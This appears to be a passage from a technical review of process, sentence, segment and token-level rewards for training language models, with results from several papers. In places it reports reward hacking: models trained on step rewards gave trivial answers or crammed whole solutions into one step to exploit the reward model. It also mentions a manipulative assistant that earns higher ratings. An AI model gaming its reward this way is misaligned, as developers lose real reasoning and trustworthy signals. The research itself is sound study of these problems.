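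The step-trained reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the solution, so ten steps at 95% each would score about 60%. The highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions per problem was correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 newer exam questions in science and mathematics, with 100 solutions each, the step-trained model's choice was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-trained model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The outcome-trained model beat the vote only on competition mathematics and did worse on the calculus, chemistry and physics exams.

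These two reward models learned from different solutions, and the outcome-trained one had over ten times as many. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test with smaller models. They used their large step-trained model as the judge and gave small reward models identical solutions with one of three kinds of label:

- whether each step was correct, up to the first mistake
- whether the whole solution was correct, meaning that the judge found no mistake in any step
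- whether the final answer was correct

Step labels produced the best reward model at every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The first two kinds of label contain the same information about a correct solution, but for an incorrect one, the step labels also show where it first went wrong. The judge and the text were the same for both, so locating the mistake improved the reward model. This is the strongest evidence in this section for judging parts, although the judge was a model, not a person.

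Whole-solution labels from the judge also worked better than checking the final answer, because some solutions reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Comparing step labels with final-answer checks would have mixed the benefit of catching faulty reasoning with the benefit of knowing where the error is.

Lightman and colleagues argue that their results are compatible with the earlier ones. In their data, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels gained an advantage as their number grew. But they used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. A reward model that judges solutions better might still make a poor training signal, since a model in training can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

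### Step rewards in 2025 and 2026

That weakness was one reason the Chinese company DeepSeek didn't use step rewards for its reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check, and that the model being trained can exploit a learned step judge, which also needs retraining. The researchers found step judges useful for ranking finished responses, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. An early version of the model, trained by reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, solved 77.9% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition.

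In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a model trained only on step rewards learned to exploit them by giving trivial responses. After a change to the reward model, the trained model put its entire solution into one long step, so its answer was no longer divided into parts.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested whether human step labels are still worth their cost. They compared reward models trained on human labels, on labels from a language model, and on labels from an automatic method. The automatic method continues a solution eight times from each step and counts the step as correct if any continuation reaches the right answer. The table shows how well each reward model found the first mistake in a solution, scored out of 100, and how often it chose a correct solution from eight candidates.

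| Source of step labels | Training samples | Finding the first mistake | Choosing from eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| A language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| None (majority vote) | – | – | 66.2 |

Reward models trained on human labels were the best at finding mistakes but the worst at choosing solutions, and none of these reward models chose solutions better than a simple vote. Zhang and colleagues explain that the test of choosing solutions counts any solution with the right answer as a success, however bad its reasoning, so a strict step judge loses points for rejecting a badly reasoned one. They also found that existing step judges often gave their lowest score to the final step, which suggests that these judges were partly scoring the answer instead of the steps. So whether step labels help depends on whether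 the developer wants correct reasoning or only correct answers.

The small-model experiment in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* shows a similar split. Step rewards led to more correct answers than final-answer rewards. But on 45 problems examined closely, 22% of solutions had valid reasoning throughout after step-reward training, compared with 40% after final-answer-reward training and 56% before training. Solutions from step-reward training were also much longer and sometimes contradicted themselves.

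This experiment averaged the step scores into one reward for the whole solution, so the training algorithm received no information about which steps were wrong. Earlier rewards can't explain the gain in accuracy, but partial credit can. If all five attempts at a problem end in a wrong answer, they get the same final-answer reward and GRPO has no difference to learn from, but the share of correct steps may still vary between them. The step reward also used more information, because it compared each step with a reference solution.

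Many recent methods add step rewards to the answer check. *VeriGate* (2026) does so because answer checks are reliable but don't assess individual steps, while step judges assess the steps but are less reliable. The method in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) rewards good reasoning about code only if the final program is correct, so plausible steps that lead to a wrong program get no reward.

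### Is a proof step like a sentence in an essay?

The steps of a proof build on each other, so one false step can invalidate everything after it, and it is reasonable to stop labelling at the first mistake. Most essays and explanations need labels all the way through, because one false sentence usually doesn't affect whether the next is true. A judge who stopped at the first mistake in the frozen-chicken answer would catch the bad advice about rinsing in sentence 2 but miss the dangerous temperature in sentence 4.

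Multiplying the scores makes little sense for an essay either. If each of 20 sentences has a 98% chance of being correct, the chance that all 20 are correct is only 67%, but an essay with one minor error may still be very good. An essay can also leave out an important point and still read smoothly, whereas when a proof skips a step, the next line visibly doesn't follow.

The comparison works better for answers whose parts depend on each other. In an explanation of how to calculate a drug dose from a patient's weight, each step relies on the one before, as do the conclusions in some legal arguments. A true but irrelevant sentence is also much like a step that PRM800K's annotators could label neutral because it was correct but didn't advance the solution.

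Mathematics and essay writing differ most in how a whole response can be judged. A final answer in mathematics can be checked easily and reliably, but the verdict on a whole essay is someone's opinion, and *DeepSeek-R1* notes that dependable rewards for writing are hard to build. The success of final-answer rewards in mathematics is therefore a poor argument for whole-response votes on essays.

Uesato and colleagues expected the choice of feedback to matter more outside mathematics. In mathematics, faulty reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also encourages sound steps. Elsewhere, bad behaviour can improve the outcome, as when a manipulative assistant gets higher satisfaction ratings. Judging each action separately might avoid rewarding such behaviour, but their experiment didn't test whether it does.

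Evidence from subjects other than mathematics is mixed. *ContextPRM* (2025) attributes step judges' poor performance in these subjects to their reliance on subject-specific signs of correctness, and reports better results from training them to judge whether each step follows from the text before it. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compares judges across 14 subjects. Among judges that only output a score, step judges did no better than outcome judges. Among judges that wrote out their reasoning first, outcome judges were clearly better, and they were the most reliable of all. But these outcome judges had a final answer to assess, which an essay doesn't provide.

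## Can part scores be learned from whole-answer judgments?

Step and sentence labels are expensive, and most preference data consist of choices between complete answers. Researchers have therefore tried to derive finer rewards from those choices, without having the judge evaluate the parts separately. Some train a reward model to score each sentence or phrase so that the combined scores predict which answer the judge chose. Others take an ordinary reward model's score for the whole answer and divide it among the tokens.

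### Fitting sentence scores to choices between answers

Qiu and colleagues trained a sentence-level reward model on about 64,000 pairs of responses. It scores a response in four steps:

1. A segmenter divides the response into sentences, and a special token marks the end of each one.
2. At each special token, the model computes a running score for the prompt and all the text so far.
3. The change in the running score since the previous special token becomes the sentence's score.
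4. The model multiplies each sentence's score by a weight and adds up the results.

The weights come from attention, a calculation that measures how closely two pieces of text are related. Here it compares the text up to the end of each sentence with the complete response. If the vector $q$ represents the complete response and $k_i$ represents the text up to the end of sentence $i$, the weight of that sentence is

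$$w_i = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q^\top k_j)}.$$

The model learns the weights and the running scores together, by minimising the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the weighted totals of the two responses.

Sentence scores can be learned from votes on whole responses only if the sentences have different weights. Suppose the running score starts at 0 and is 2, 1 and 3 after three sentences, so the sentence scores are +2, −1 and +2. If every sentence has weight $w$, the total is $3w$. If the running score after the first sentence were −5 instead, the sentence scores would be −5, +6 and +2, but the total would still be $3w$ because the intermediate running scores cancel. The votes therefore can't be used to tell which set of sentence scores is right, and the model is in effect scoring only the complete response. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the two totals are 0.5 and 2.6, so the votes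 can help distinguish the two sets. But the model learns the weights from the same votes, so a wrong weight can compensate for a wrong sentence score.

RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. Averaged over its four categories, accuracy was 80.7% for the sentence-level model, 2.7 points higher than for a whole-response model. About two-thirds of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose by 7.1 points, compared with only 0.1 on safety. A variant that weighted the running scores instead of the differences between them reached 79.8%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on scoring sentences separately. RewardBench evaluates only the total score, so a model could do well on it with poor sentence scores.

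### Sentence rewards in training

Qiu and colleagues then used their reward models to train language models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often an automated judge, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the trained model's answers to those of the same model before this training. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are sets of test prompts, and the length-controlled rate corrects for automated judges' preference for longer answers. Each cell gives the 3B model's result first and the 8B model's second.

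| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | Length on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response model | 71.6 / 69.3 | 56.0 / 59.7 | 74.9 / 58.7 | 467 / 1,587 |
| Token-level model | 70.1 / 73.6 | 55.1 / 60.9 | 74.7 / 63.8 | 2,190 / 2,105 |
| Whole-response model, converted to sentence scores | 54.9 / 68.8 | 57.9 / 65.0 | 48.8 / 61.4 | 219 / 1,437 |
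| Sentence-level model, one total per response | 77.3 / 70.9 | 60.3 / 63.4 | 74.4 / 58.7 | 623 / 1,550 |
| Sentence-level model, one reward per sentence | 78.4 / 75.7 | 60.3 / 71.5 | 76.0 / 63.0 | 558 / 1,447 |

The fairest test of the reward unit is to use the same sentence-level reward model twice, once with a single total reward and once with a reward per sentence. On the 8B model, sentence rewards raised the length-controlled win rate by 8.1 points. On the 3B model, they made no difference to that rate and raised the raw win rate by 1.1 points, or about nine of 805 prompts. The 3B model's improvement over ordinary training therefore came almost entirely from the different reward model. Each result comes from a single random seed, and some apparently minor choices had a larger effect than that 1.1-point difference. For example, leaving out the special token lowered the 3B model's raw win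 rate to 74.7%.

Token rewards made the 3B model's answers nearly five times as long as whole-response rewards did, with an average length of 2,190. This is probably in characters, since the evaluation limited answers to 512 tokens, and it suggests that many answers ran close to that limit. On the 8B model, token rewards increased length much less and gave the best result on Arena-Hard, ahead of sentence rewards by four prompts out of 500.

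A whole-response model can be converted to score sentences by using the change in its running score over each sentence as that sentence's reward. This lowered the raw AlpacaEval rate on both models, by nearly 17 points on the 3B model. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a whole-response model scores sentences inaccurately. Length may be part of the explanation, though, because the 3B model's answers shrank to less than half their previous length and the length-controlled rates rose. The 3B results on AlpacaEval are also identical to those listed for a variant that averages the sentence scores. If the conversion also divided by the number of sentences, stopping early would increase the reward of any response with a positive total.

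### Phrases as the unit

Yin and colleagues published a similar method in January 2025, but their segments are usually phrases, each beginning where the next token is hard to predict. The reward model scores each segment directly and is trained to give the chosen response in a pair a higher average score than the rejected one.

Averaging assumes that people prefer the answer whose parts are better on average. The researchers chose it after looking at examples in their data, and they note that other datasets may need a different rule. It suits a judge who rejects an answer for being vague throughout, but not one who rejects it for a single dangerous error. Suppose every segment of a flawless answer scores 1, and a second answer matches it except for one bad segment. For the second answer's average to be two points lower, the bad segment has to score −11 if there are six segments and −119 if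 there are sixty. Training is unlikely to produce such extreme scores, so the reward model will probably lower the scores of harmless segments as well, which makes single errors especially hard to locate in long answers.

During training, the method divides each segment's score equally among its tokens. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for three starting models. An automated judge compares each model's answers with a fixed set of answers. A dash means the researchers didn't report that combination.

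| Source of the reward | Phi-3-mini (%) | Phi-3.1-mini (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.9 | 14.9 | 16.3 |
| Whole-response model | 27.1 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| Sentence-level model | 25.6 | – | – |
| Token-level model | 27.8 | 22.5 | 23.8 |
| Segment-level model | 31.1 | 26.2 | 25.1 |
| Segment-level model, one total per response | 27.2 | – | – |
| Whole-response model, applied to segments | 14.4 | – | – |

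Segments did best on all three models, although their lead over tokens on Llama 3 was only 1.3 points. The "sentences" here could end at a comma, so their weak result doesn't contradict Qiu and colleagues. But the two experiments suggest different sources for the benefit. When Yin and colleagues used their segment-level model to give a single total, the gain over ordinary training disappeared, whereas Qiu and colleagues' 3B model kept nearly all of its gain when used the same way.

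The gain also depended on adjusting scores for position. Segments near the start of a response tend to get different scores from those near the end, so the method compares each score with the usual range at that position. When it used the same range for every position, or made no adjustment, the length-controlled rate was between 17% and 20%, well below the rate for ordinary whole-response training.

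Training Phi-3-mini with a whole-response reward model that scored segments made it worse than before training, and its raw win rate fell to 6.5%. One likely reason is that such a reward model never learns to score unfinished text. The method's formula also suggests that each segment was rewarded with the score of the response so far, not with how much the segment changed that score. Training would then have had the wrong goal even if the scores were accurate.

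### Dividing a score that already exists

*S2T-RLHF* estimates how much each sentence contributes to a response's score without training a new reward model. It deletes one word from a sentence and records how much the score of the whole response changes. It does this up to three times per sentence. A formula from bargaining theory then converts these changes into each sentence's share of the reward, and is meant to prevent one striking sentence from receiving most of it. A small network, trained alongside the language model, divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

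Word deletion is a crude test of a sentence's contribution. Removing "carbon" from "The third most common gas is carbon dioxide" leaves a sentence that is still false and now also garbled, so a lower score might reflect only the damaged wording.

The shares affect training through the formula

$$A_t = A\,\big[(1-m) + m\,\mathrm{clip}(w_t/\bar{w})\big],$$

where $A$ is the advantage of the whole response, $w_t$ is the share of token $t$, $\bar{w}$ is the average share, and $m$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The clip function limits extreme values. No share is negative, so every token's advantage has the same sign as that of the whole response. If the atmosphere reply does better than expected, training still makes "carbon dioxide" more probable, though perhaps by less than the correct words around it.

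GPT-4o-mini preferred the resulting model's answers to those from ordinary RLHF in about 53% of comparisons and preferred the ordinary answers in 36.5%. But estimating each sentence's importance contributed little to this advantage. In a test of the method's components, the full version won 53.3% of comparisons and lost 38.3%, while a version that gave every sentence an equal share won 51.4% and lost 38.8%. A version that divided each sentence's share equally among its tokens did worse, winning 48.5% and losing 39.1%. The deletions also caused most of the extra computation, which increased the time per training step from 11.7 to 21.2 seconds.

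The researchers mainly wanted to make training steadier. Over the first 1,000 steps, the average step-to-step change in the training objective fell from 0.011 to 0.001. However, the reported spread around each average was larger than the average.

Li, Xiong and colleagues handle good parts of bad answers differently, by leaving out of training any segment whose score contradicts the verdict on the whole response. Training skips low-scoring segments in chosen responses and high-scoring segments in rejected ones. If the judge chose the atmosphere reply, a low score for the carbon dioxide sentence would prevent training from reinforcing it. Judged by a panel of three human annotators and GPT-4, models trained this way won 86% of comparisons with the starting model, over ten points more than models trained without the method. The reward model had also learned from the step labels in PRM800K,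 so the result doesn't test whole-answer votes alone.

### Finding influential tokens from gradients

A reward model's gradient shows how its score would change if the input changed slightly. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, use it to estimate how the score would differ if the language model had written other tokens. From this they calculate $d_t$, which is positive if making token $t$ more probable should raise the score and negative if it should lower it. In a response of $T$ tokens with a GRPO advantage of $A$, each token then gets the advantage

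$$\tilde{A}_t = A\,T\,\frac{\exp(A\,d_t/\tau)}{\sum_{u}\exp(A\,d_u/\tau)}.$$

The setting $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are, and in the main experiments all weights stay between a quarter and four. Suppose a response has three tokens with $d$ values of 1, 0 and −1, and $\tau$ is 1. If $A$ is 1, the tokens get advantages of about 2.00, 0.73 and 0.27. If $A$ is −1, they get about −0.27, −0.73 and −2.00. The token that appears to lower the score gets most of the penalty, but the others still get some.

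With this method, the base version of Qwen3-14B had a win rate of 49.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 37.4% with ordinary GRPO. The gain was much smaller on the instruction-tuned version, from 72.8% to 73.7%, which is within the variation between runs. The method added less than 10% to the computing time.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether it matters which tokens get the large weights. When they shuffled the weights among the tokens of each response, the win rate fell to 32.6%, below ordinary GRPO. The gain therefore depended on matching the weights to the right tokens, not just on making them unequal.

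However, the right tokens for training aren't necessarily the ones a person would mark. In one example, a response about the Amazon rainforest discusses rainfall under the heading "Tap water". The method puts a larger penalty on "water", while a human reader would probably object to "Tap". In another, a response corrects "the Greek Empire" with the words "or more accurately, Ancient Greece", and "accurately" gets a very high weight. A reward model that had learned to favour careful-sounding language would also give that word a high weight.

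### Giving each reward to its own tokens

Responses sometimes receive several rewards at once. A model that writes database queries might earn one reward for using the required format, one for a query that runs and one for a query that returns the right result. If all three are spread evenly across the response, a wrong query in a correctly formatted answer also gets credit for the format. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called MRTPO that finds the tokens relevant to each reward separately.

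It runs the finished response through the language model again with two different prompts. One prompt includes the information behind every check, such as the required format, the database's error message and a correct query. The other leaves out the information for one of the checks. If a token's predicted probabilities change a lot between the two, the method treats that token as relevant to the missing check. The weight of token $t$ is

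$$w_t = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_t}{\bar{q}},$$

where $q_t$ is the size of the change and $\bar{q}$ is its average over the response. With $\beta = 0.5$, the researchers' setting, a token with five times the average change gets a weight of 3, and one with no change gets 0.5. In one example, a query used "greater than or equal to 30" where it should have used "greater than 30", and most of the penalty for the wrong result fell on those symbols.

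Zhai and colleagues compared MRTPO with a method that uses the same rewards but spreads each one evenly across the response. On database queries, MRTPO raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 71.6% to 73.2%. Shuffling the weights within each response lowered it to 71.0%, so position mattered here too. Using one set of weights for all the rewards combined gave 72.6%. MRTPO also helped with rewards that depend on only a few tokens. After ten training steps, a small model trained to call software tools produced the required format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% when the rewards were spread evenly.

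They also tested whether the credit goes to the right part of the response, using instructions that a program can verify by reading a known part of it. For example, an instruction to end with a certain phrase depends only on the last few words. In responses from the 7B model that followed such instructions, the checked part made up 10% of the tokens and had 28% of the total change in predictions. Since half the credit is always spread evenly, the checked part would receive about 19% of it. That is nearly twice what it would get under an even division, but about four-fifths of the credit would still go to the rest of the response.

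All these rewards came from programs, not from people comparing answers. The method also needs a written description of what each reward checks, which a simple vote doesn't include. A judge could supply that description by adding a reason, such as "the temperature is wrong", but Zhai and colleagues leave rewards from less mechanical judges to future work.

### Do the scores match what people meant?

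Most of these experiments show that inferred scores can produce models that automated judges prefer, but not that people disliked the sentences that scored low. Qiu and colleagues' experiment may not have involved any human judgments. They describe their preference labels as human, but the labels come from UltraFeedback, a dataset that is described in its title as AI feedback. DeepSeek-V3, which judged the final answers, agreed with human judgments about 70% of the time.

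Different part scores can explain the same votes, which is one reason to doubt that part scores can be learned from whole-answer judgments. Suppose people prefer replies that correctly name argon, and those replies also tend to end with a short summary. A reward model could fit the votes by giving a high score to either the argon sentence or the summary. More data would help only if it included enough replies with only one of the two.

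Votes about omissions cause a different problem. If a judge rejects the frozen-chicken answer because it never mentions thawing, the model has to give the answer a low total score. It can do this only by lowering the scores of sentences that are there, so some of them will be scored too low because another sentence is missing. More votes of the same kind could reinforce this error.

Hand-picked examples don't settle the question. Qiu and colleagues compare answers about Christmas traditions from models trained with different rewards. In the answer from the model trained on token rewards, they mark a claim about adults filling their own stockings as incorrect. The same sentence appears in the answer from the model trained on sentence rewards, where they leave it unmarked.

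The best evidence that whole-answer judgments can produce meaningful part scores comes from Uesato and colleagues' mathematics experiment, in which a model trained only on final answers largely agreed with human labels of individual steps. But a poor sentence in an essay, unlike most wrong steps in a solution, may not affect the overall verdict.

A similar test for ordinary answers would need whole-answer preferences and marked errors on the same kind of text, and Wu and colleagues' QA-Feedback dataset has both. Researchers could train a sentence-level reward model on the preferences alone, then check whether its lowest-scoring sentences are the ones that workers marked as false or irrelevant. The agreement between two workers would provide a benchmark for the model's results. The model should also do better than a simple rule, such as always picking the longest sentence.

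Marks collected separately still might not reveal why people voted as they did. Editing the answers would test more directly whether the scores reflect those reasons. Researchers could take answers that people had rejected, correct only the lowest-scoring sentence in each, and ask the same people to vote again. For comparison, they would correct a different faulty sentence in another copy of each answer. If the scores reflect the reasons for the original votes, correcting the lowest-scoring sentence should change more votes than correcting the other one.

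## How do marked spans and edits become training data?

A mark on a sentence has to be turned into a training signal before a language model can learn from it. A developer might have someone fix the marked text and then train the model to prefer the new version, or might attach a reward to the marked words. Since 2026, researchers have also shown written feedback to the model and measured how its predictions change.

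### Rewriting one marked span at a time

CH-Wang and colleagues turned marks into pairs of responses. They had GPT-4.1 write difficult questions about Yelp reviews, news, Wikipedia and AI research papers, and had Llama 3.1 8B write two answers to each question. Four annotators marked both answers, gave their reasons, and chose the better one.

The 277 responses in the dataset contain 1,303 disliked spans and only 145 liked ones. Llama then revised each of its responses in a chain of steps. Its prompt contained the response, all of one annotator's marks and reasons, and the source document, with an instruction to fix exactly one disliked span per step. A response with three disliked spans therefore led to three new versions, each built on the one before. A program checked how much text had changed, and the researchers discarded and regenerated any chain that combined several edits in one step.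 Each of the 1,303 steps became a preference pair in which the later version counts as better.

The annotators judged spans, but each of these pairs still compares two complete responses. Training can use a mark's location only because the two versions are nearly the same everywhere else.

Marking added little work, since annotators had to read a hard question and two long answers either way. They spent 455 seconds on a pair of responses with the full procedure and 419 seconds when they only chose the better one, a difference of 9%. The full procedure yields 10.4 preference pairs on average instead of one, so the researchers calculate that it is more than nine times as fast per pair. They also warn against simply counting pairs, since some kinds may be more useful for training than others.

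All four annotators worked on a shared set of 100 items. They agreed moderately on which response was better (kappa 0.47) but hardly at all on exact spans and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that nobody had to mark every flaw, so an annotator might well have accepted marks that only a colleague made. Translators reviewing each other's marks often did so, but this study didn't include such a review.

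### Which differences are significant?

The researchers trained Llama on several kinds of pairs and had people compare the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts. They summarised the 263 comparisons as Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. An automated judge made another 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts. The brackets show the 95% interval for each model's difference from the best model.

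| Training data | Elo, human judges | Elo, automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 (−305 to −71) | 1355 (−314 to −223) |
| Final rewrites, as examples to imitate | 1377 (−310 to −70) | 1353 (−313 to −234) |
| Two original responses, ranked by an annotator | 1465 (−247 to −4) | 1376 (−291 to −207) |
| Original response and its first edit | 1525 (−183 to +52) | 1435 (−232 to −147) |
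| Original response and its full rewrite | 1612 (−155 to +52) | 1617 (−57 to +31) |
| Stepwise edits, cut to 277 pairs | 1620 (−120 to +105) | 1602 (−76 to +28) |
| Stepwise edits, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

On the usual Elo scale, the 169-point lead of stepwise edits over ranked responses means winning about 73% of comparisons. With human judges, this lead is barely significant, as its interval ends four points short of zero. The human judgments don't show that stepwise edits are better than full rewrites or even first edits. The automated judge clearly separates stepwise edits from first edits, but not from full rewrites. The researchers also claim that first edits beat ranked responses, but the intervals can't confirm this because they compare each model only with the best one.

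The experiment therefore favours rewriting over voting, but gives no good reason to break a rewrite into steps. The advantage over voting may not come from the edited pairs alone, because every model trained on them had first learned to imitate the final rewrites, while the model trained on ranked responses had not. Imitation alone did not improve the Elo score, but it may have prepared the model for the next stage.

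The rewrites also contained new text, written with access to the annotator's reasons and the source document. Annotators who vote can only choose between two existing answers, so if both are shallow, training rewards a shallow answer. A fairer test of span marking would compare rewrites based on marked spans with rewrites based on a general comment, such as "too shallow, and it misreads the source".

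### Why near-identical pairs can derail training

CH-Wang and colleagues tried four loss functions for each kind of pair and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. Plain DPO worked best for ranked responses. APO-down, one of several variants designed for very similar responses, worked best for all the edited pairs. Training with plain DPO on stepwise edits could degenerate catastrophically.

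The DPO loss for a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

The DPO loss falls whenever the gap between the two terms widens, even if both responses become less probable. Suppose training makes the chosen response 10 times less probable and the rejected response 1,000 times less probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.49. The lost probability has gone to other text, which may be worse than either response. CH-Wang and colleagues mention this effect, known as likelihood displacement, as one reason DPO can fail on such pairs.

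Small edits probably make training more likely to lower the probability of the corrected version along with the rejected one. Take two versions of the atmosphere reply that differ only in "argon" and "carbon dioxide". The words before the edit have the same probability in both versions, so they cancel out of the loss. The words after the edit are also the same, but the loss pushes their probability up in the corrected version and down in the rejected one. The model treats the two contexts almost alike, so lowering the probability of those words in the rejected version tends to lower it in the corrected one too.

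### When an edit breaks its surroundings

Suppose the next sentence in the atmosphere reply is "Plants absorb it during photosynthesis." Once an editor changes "carbon dioxide" to "argon", that sentence becomes false. A preference pair would still label the edited version as better, and training would make the false statement about argon more probable.

CH-Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by letting the model revise text around the marked span where coherence required it. They acknowledge that some intermediate versions may still be worse than the ones before them, because the style or purpose of the edited part no longer fits the rest. A finished rewrite can have the same problem. In an example from their appendix, a response about a restaurant review introduces a numbered list as the reviewer's expectations, and the rewrite removes the introduction but keeps the list.

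Training only on the original and the final version avoids rewarding the flawed versions in between, and the Elo scores suggest that little would be lost. A judge could also compare each edited response as a whole with the previous one and discard any step that made it worse. That would add a whole-response judgment to every edit, but it would catch damage outside the marked span.

### Rewards for the edited words

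An edit can also provide rewards for individual tokens. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, proceed as follows:

1. They take the less preferred of two responses from an existing dataset.
2. An editor improves it while changing as little as possible.
3. A reward model scores every token, and learns to give the edited response a higher average score than the original.
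4. Reinforcement learning gives each token of a new response its own score as a reward.

If both versions have $T$ tokens and the unchanged tokens keep their scores, the difference between the two averages depends only on the set $U$ of changed positions:

$$R(y') - R(y) = \frac{1}{T}\left(\sum_{t\in U} r'_t - \sum_{t\in U} r_t\right).$$

Here $r'_t$ and $r_t$ are the scores of token $t$ in the edited response $y'$ and the original $y$. Training raises the scores of the new words and lowers those of the words they replaced.

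In the researchers' example, an answer wrongly lists iron as the third most abundant element in the Earth's crust. The editor changes it to aluminium and rewrites a later sentence about what iron does, so even this minimal correction affects two places. The editor leaves the misspellings "minermal" and "ricks" unchanged, and the formula treats them as neutral.

The assumption that unchanged words keep their scores fails when an edit makes the surrounding text wrong. If an edit replaces "carbon dioxide" with "argon", the next sentence, "Plants absorb it during photosynthesis", becomes false and should score lower, although none of its words changed. Many edits also change the length of a response, and then the scores of unchanged words no longer cancel exactly.

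The method allows for human editors, but Claude-2 made the edits in the experiment. The researchers used the edits to train LLaMA 7B, and used Claude to compare the trained model's answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

| Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary preference pairs, one reward per response | 46.5 ± 1.8 |
| Edited pairs, one reward per response | 51.2 ± 1.8 |
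| Edited pairs, token rewards | 51.6 ± 1.8 |

Of the 5.1-point gain, 4.7 points came from replacing ordinary pairs with edited ones. The other 0.4 points came from token rewards and could easily be chance. The 4.7 points don't isolate the effect of editing either, because Xu and colleagues took the 46.5% figure from an earlier paper. Claude-2 could also add facts that LLaMA 7B didn't know, whereas an ordinary preference label adds no text.

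Edited pairs raised the reward model's accuracy from 58.2% to 85.2%, but it may simply be easier to tell an edited response from its original than to tell two independent responses apart. Reinforcement learning with token rewards reached its best result in two hours, while ordinary RLHF took four.

### From written criticism to token rewards

Text2Grad, Wang and colleagues' method, starts from a written critique and has to work out which words the critique is about:

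1. GPT-4o reasons about a response, writes a critique, and quotes the phrases that the critique praises or faults.
2. Llama 3.1 8B learns from these examples to produce critiques and quotations for new responses, and serves as the reward model.
3. A program finds each quotation in the response and gives its tokens +1 or −1. All other tokens get 0.
4. Reinforcement learning uses these token rewards, together with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

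The program found more than 97.5% of GPT-4o's quotations. People who checked samples of the critiques and marks accepted 82% to 94% of them, depending on the task. The smaller reward model reproduced GPT-4o's marks much less reliably. On general questions, it found only 22% of the tokens GPT-4o had faulted, and only 46% of the tokens it faulted had also been faulted by GPT-4o.

The table compares Text2Grad with ordinary proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that here uses one score per response. ROUGE-L measures similarity to a human-written summary.

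| Training | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Programming problems solved (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.195 | 61.1 | 22.6 |
| PPO, one score per response | 0.262 | 62.5 | 32.4 |
| Text2Grad, marks made without prior reasoning | 0.275 | 59.2 | 28.6 |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1 | 34.7 |

These results support the method better than its argument about discounting does, but they don't show that finer rewards help regardless of the quality of the marks. When GPT-4o marked phrases without reasoning first, Text2Grad did worse than training with a single score on programming and general questions.

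Further tests on summaries support this. When the annotator labelled individual tokens instead of selected phrases, about 70% of tokens received a reward, including many function words such as "the" and "of", and ROUGE-L was 0.196, about the same as before reinforcement learning. Within marked phrases, giving most of the reward to nouns and verbs produced 0.237, and giving more to the earlier words produced 0.253, both below ordinary PPO. Marks based on human feedback produced 0.286, close to the 0.291 from GPT-4o's marks.

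In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o criticised a summary for leaving out a writer's worry that a publisher might reject the manuscript. GPT-4o has to quote the text it faults from the summary itself, so it marked the phrases "first time author" and "finding a good editor". The annotation instructions permit this when a phrase takes up space that more important content could use. Training can then discourage those phrases, but the negative rewards don't specify what the model should have written.

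### Feedback on the whole response, updates to single tokens

A method called self-distillation doesn't need anyone to mark the words at fault. In the version from Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, a model writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ and receives written feedback $f$. The same model then processes its original response again, this time with the feedback in its prompt, and calculates a new probability for each token. The advantage of token $t$ is

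$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose a user responds to the atmosphere reply with "You've got one of the gases wrong." At the point where the model wrote "carbon", it gave that word a probability of 0.6 and "argon" 0.2. When the model is also shown the user's message, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.9. The advantage of "carbon" is therefore −3.0, while a word such as "gas", whose probability hardly changes, has an advantage near zero. The method can also calculate advantages for words the model didn't write, such as "argon", which gets +1.5. Training can therefore make the right word more likely even if the user never supplied it, as long as the model can infer it from the feedback.

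Here, feedback is given on the whole response, but updates are applied token by token. In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, a model wrote code that returned the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The negative advantages fell mainly on the code that set the end of the range.

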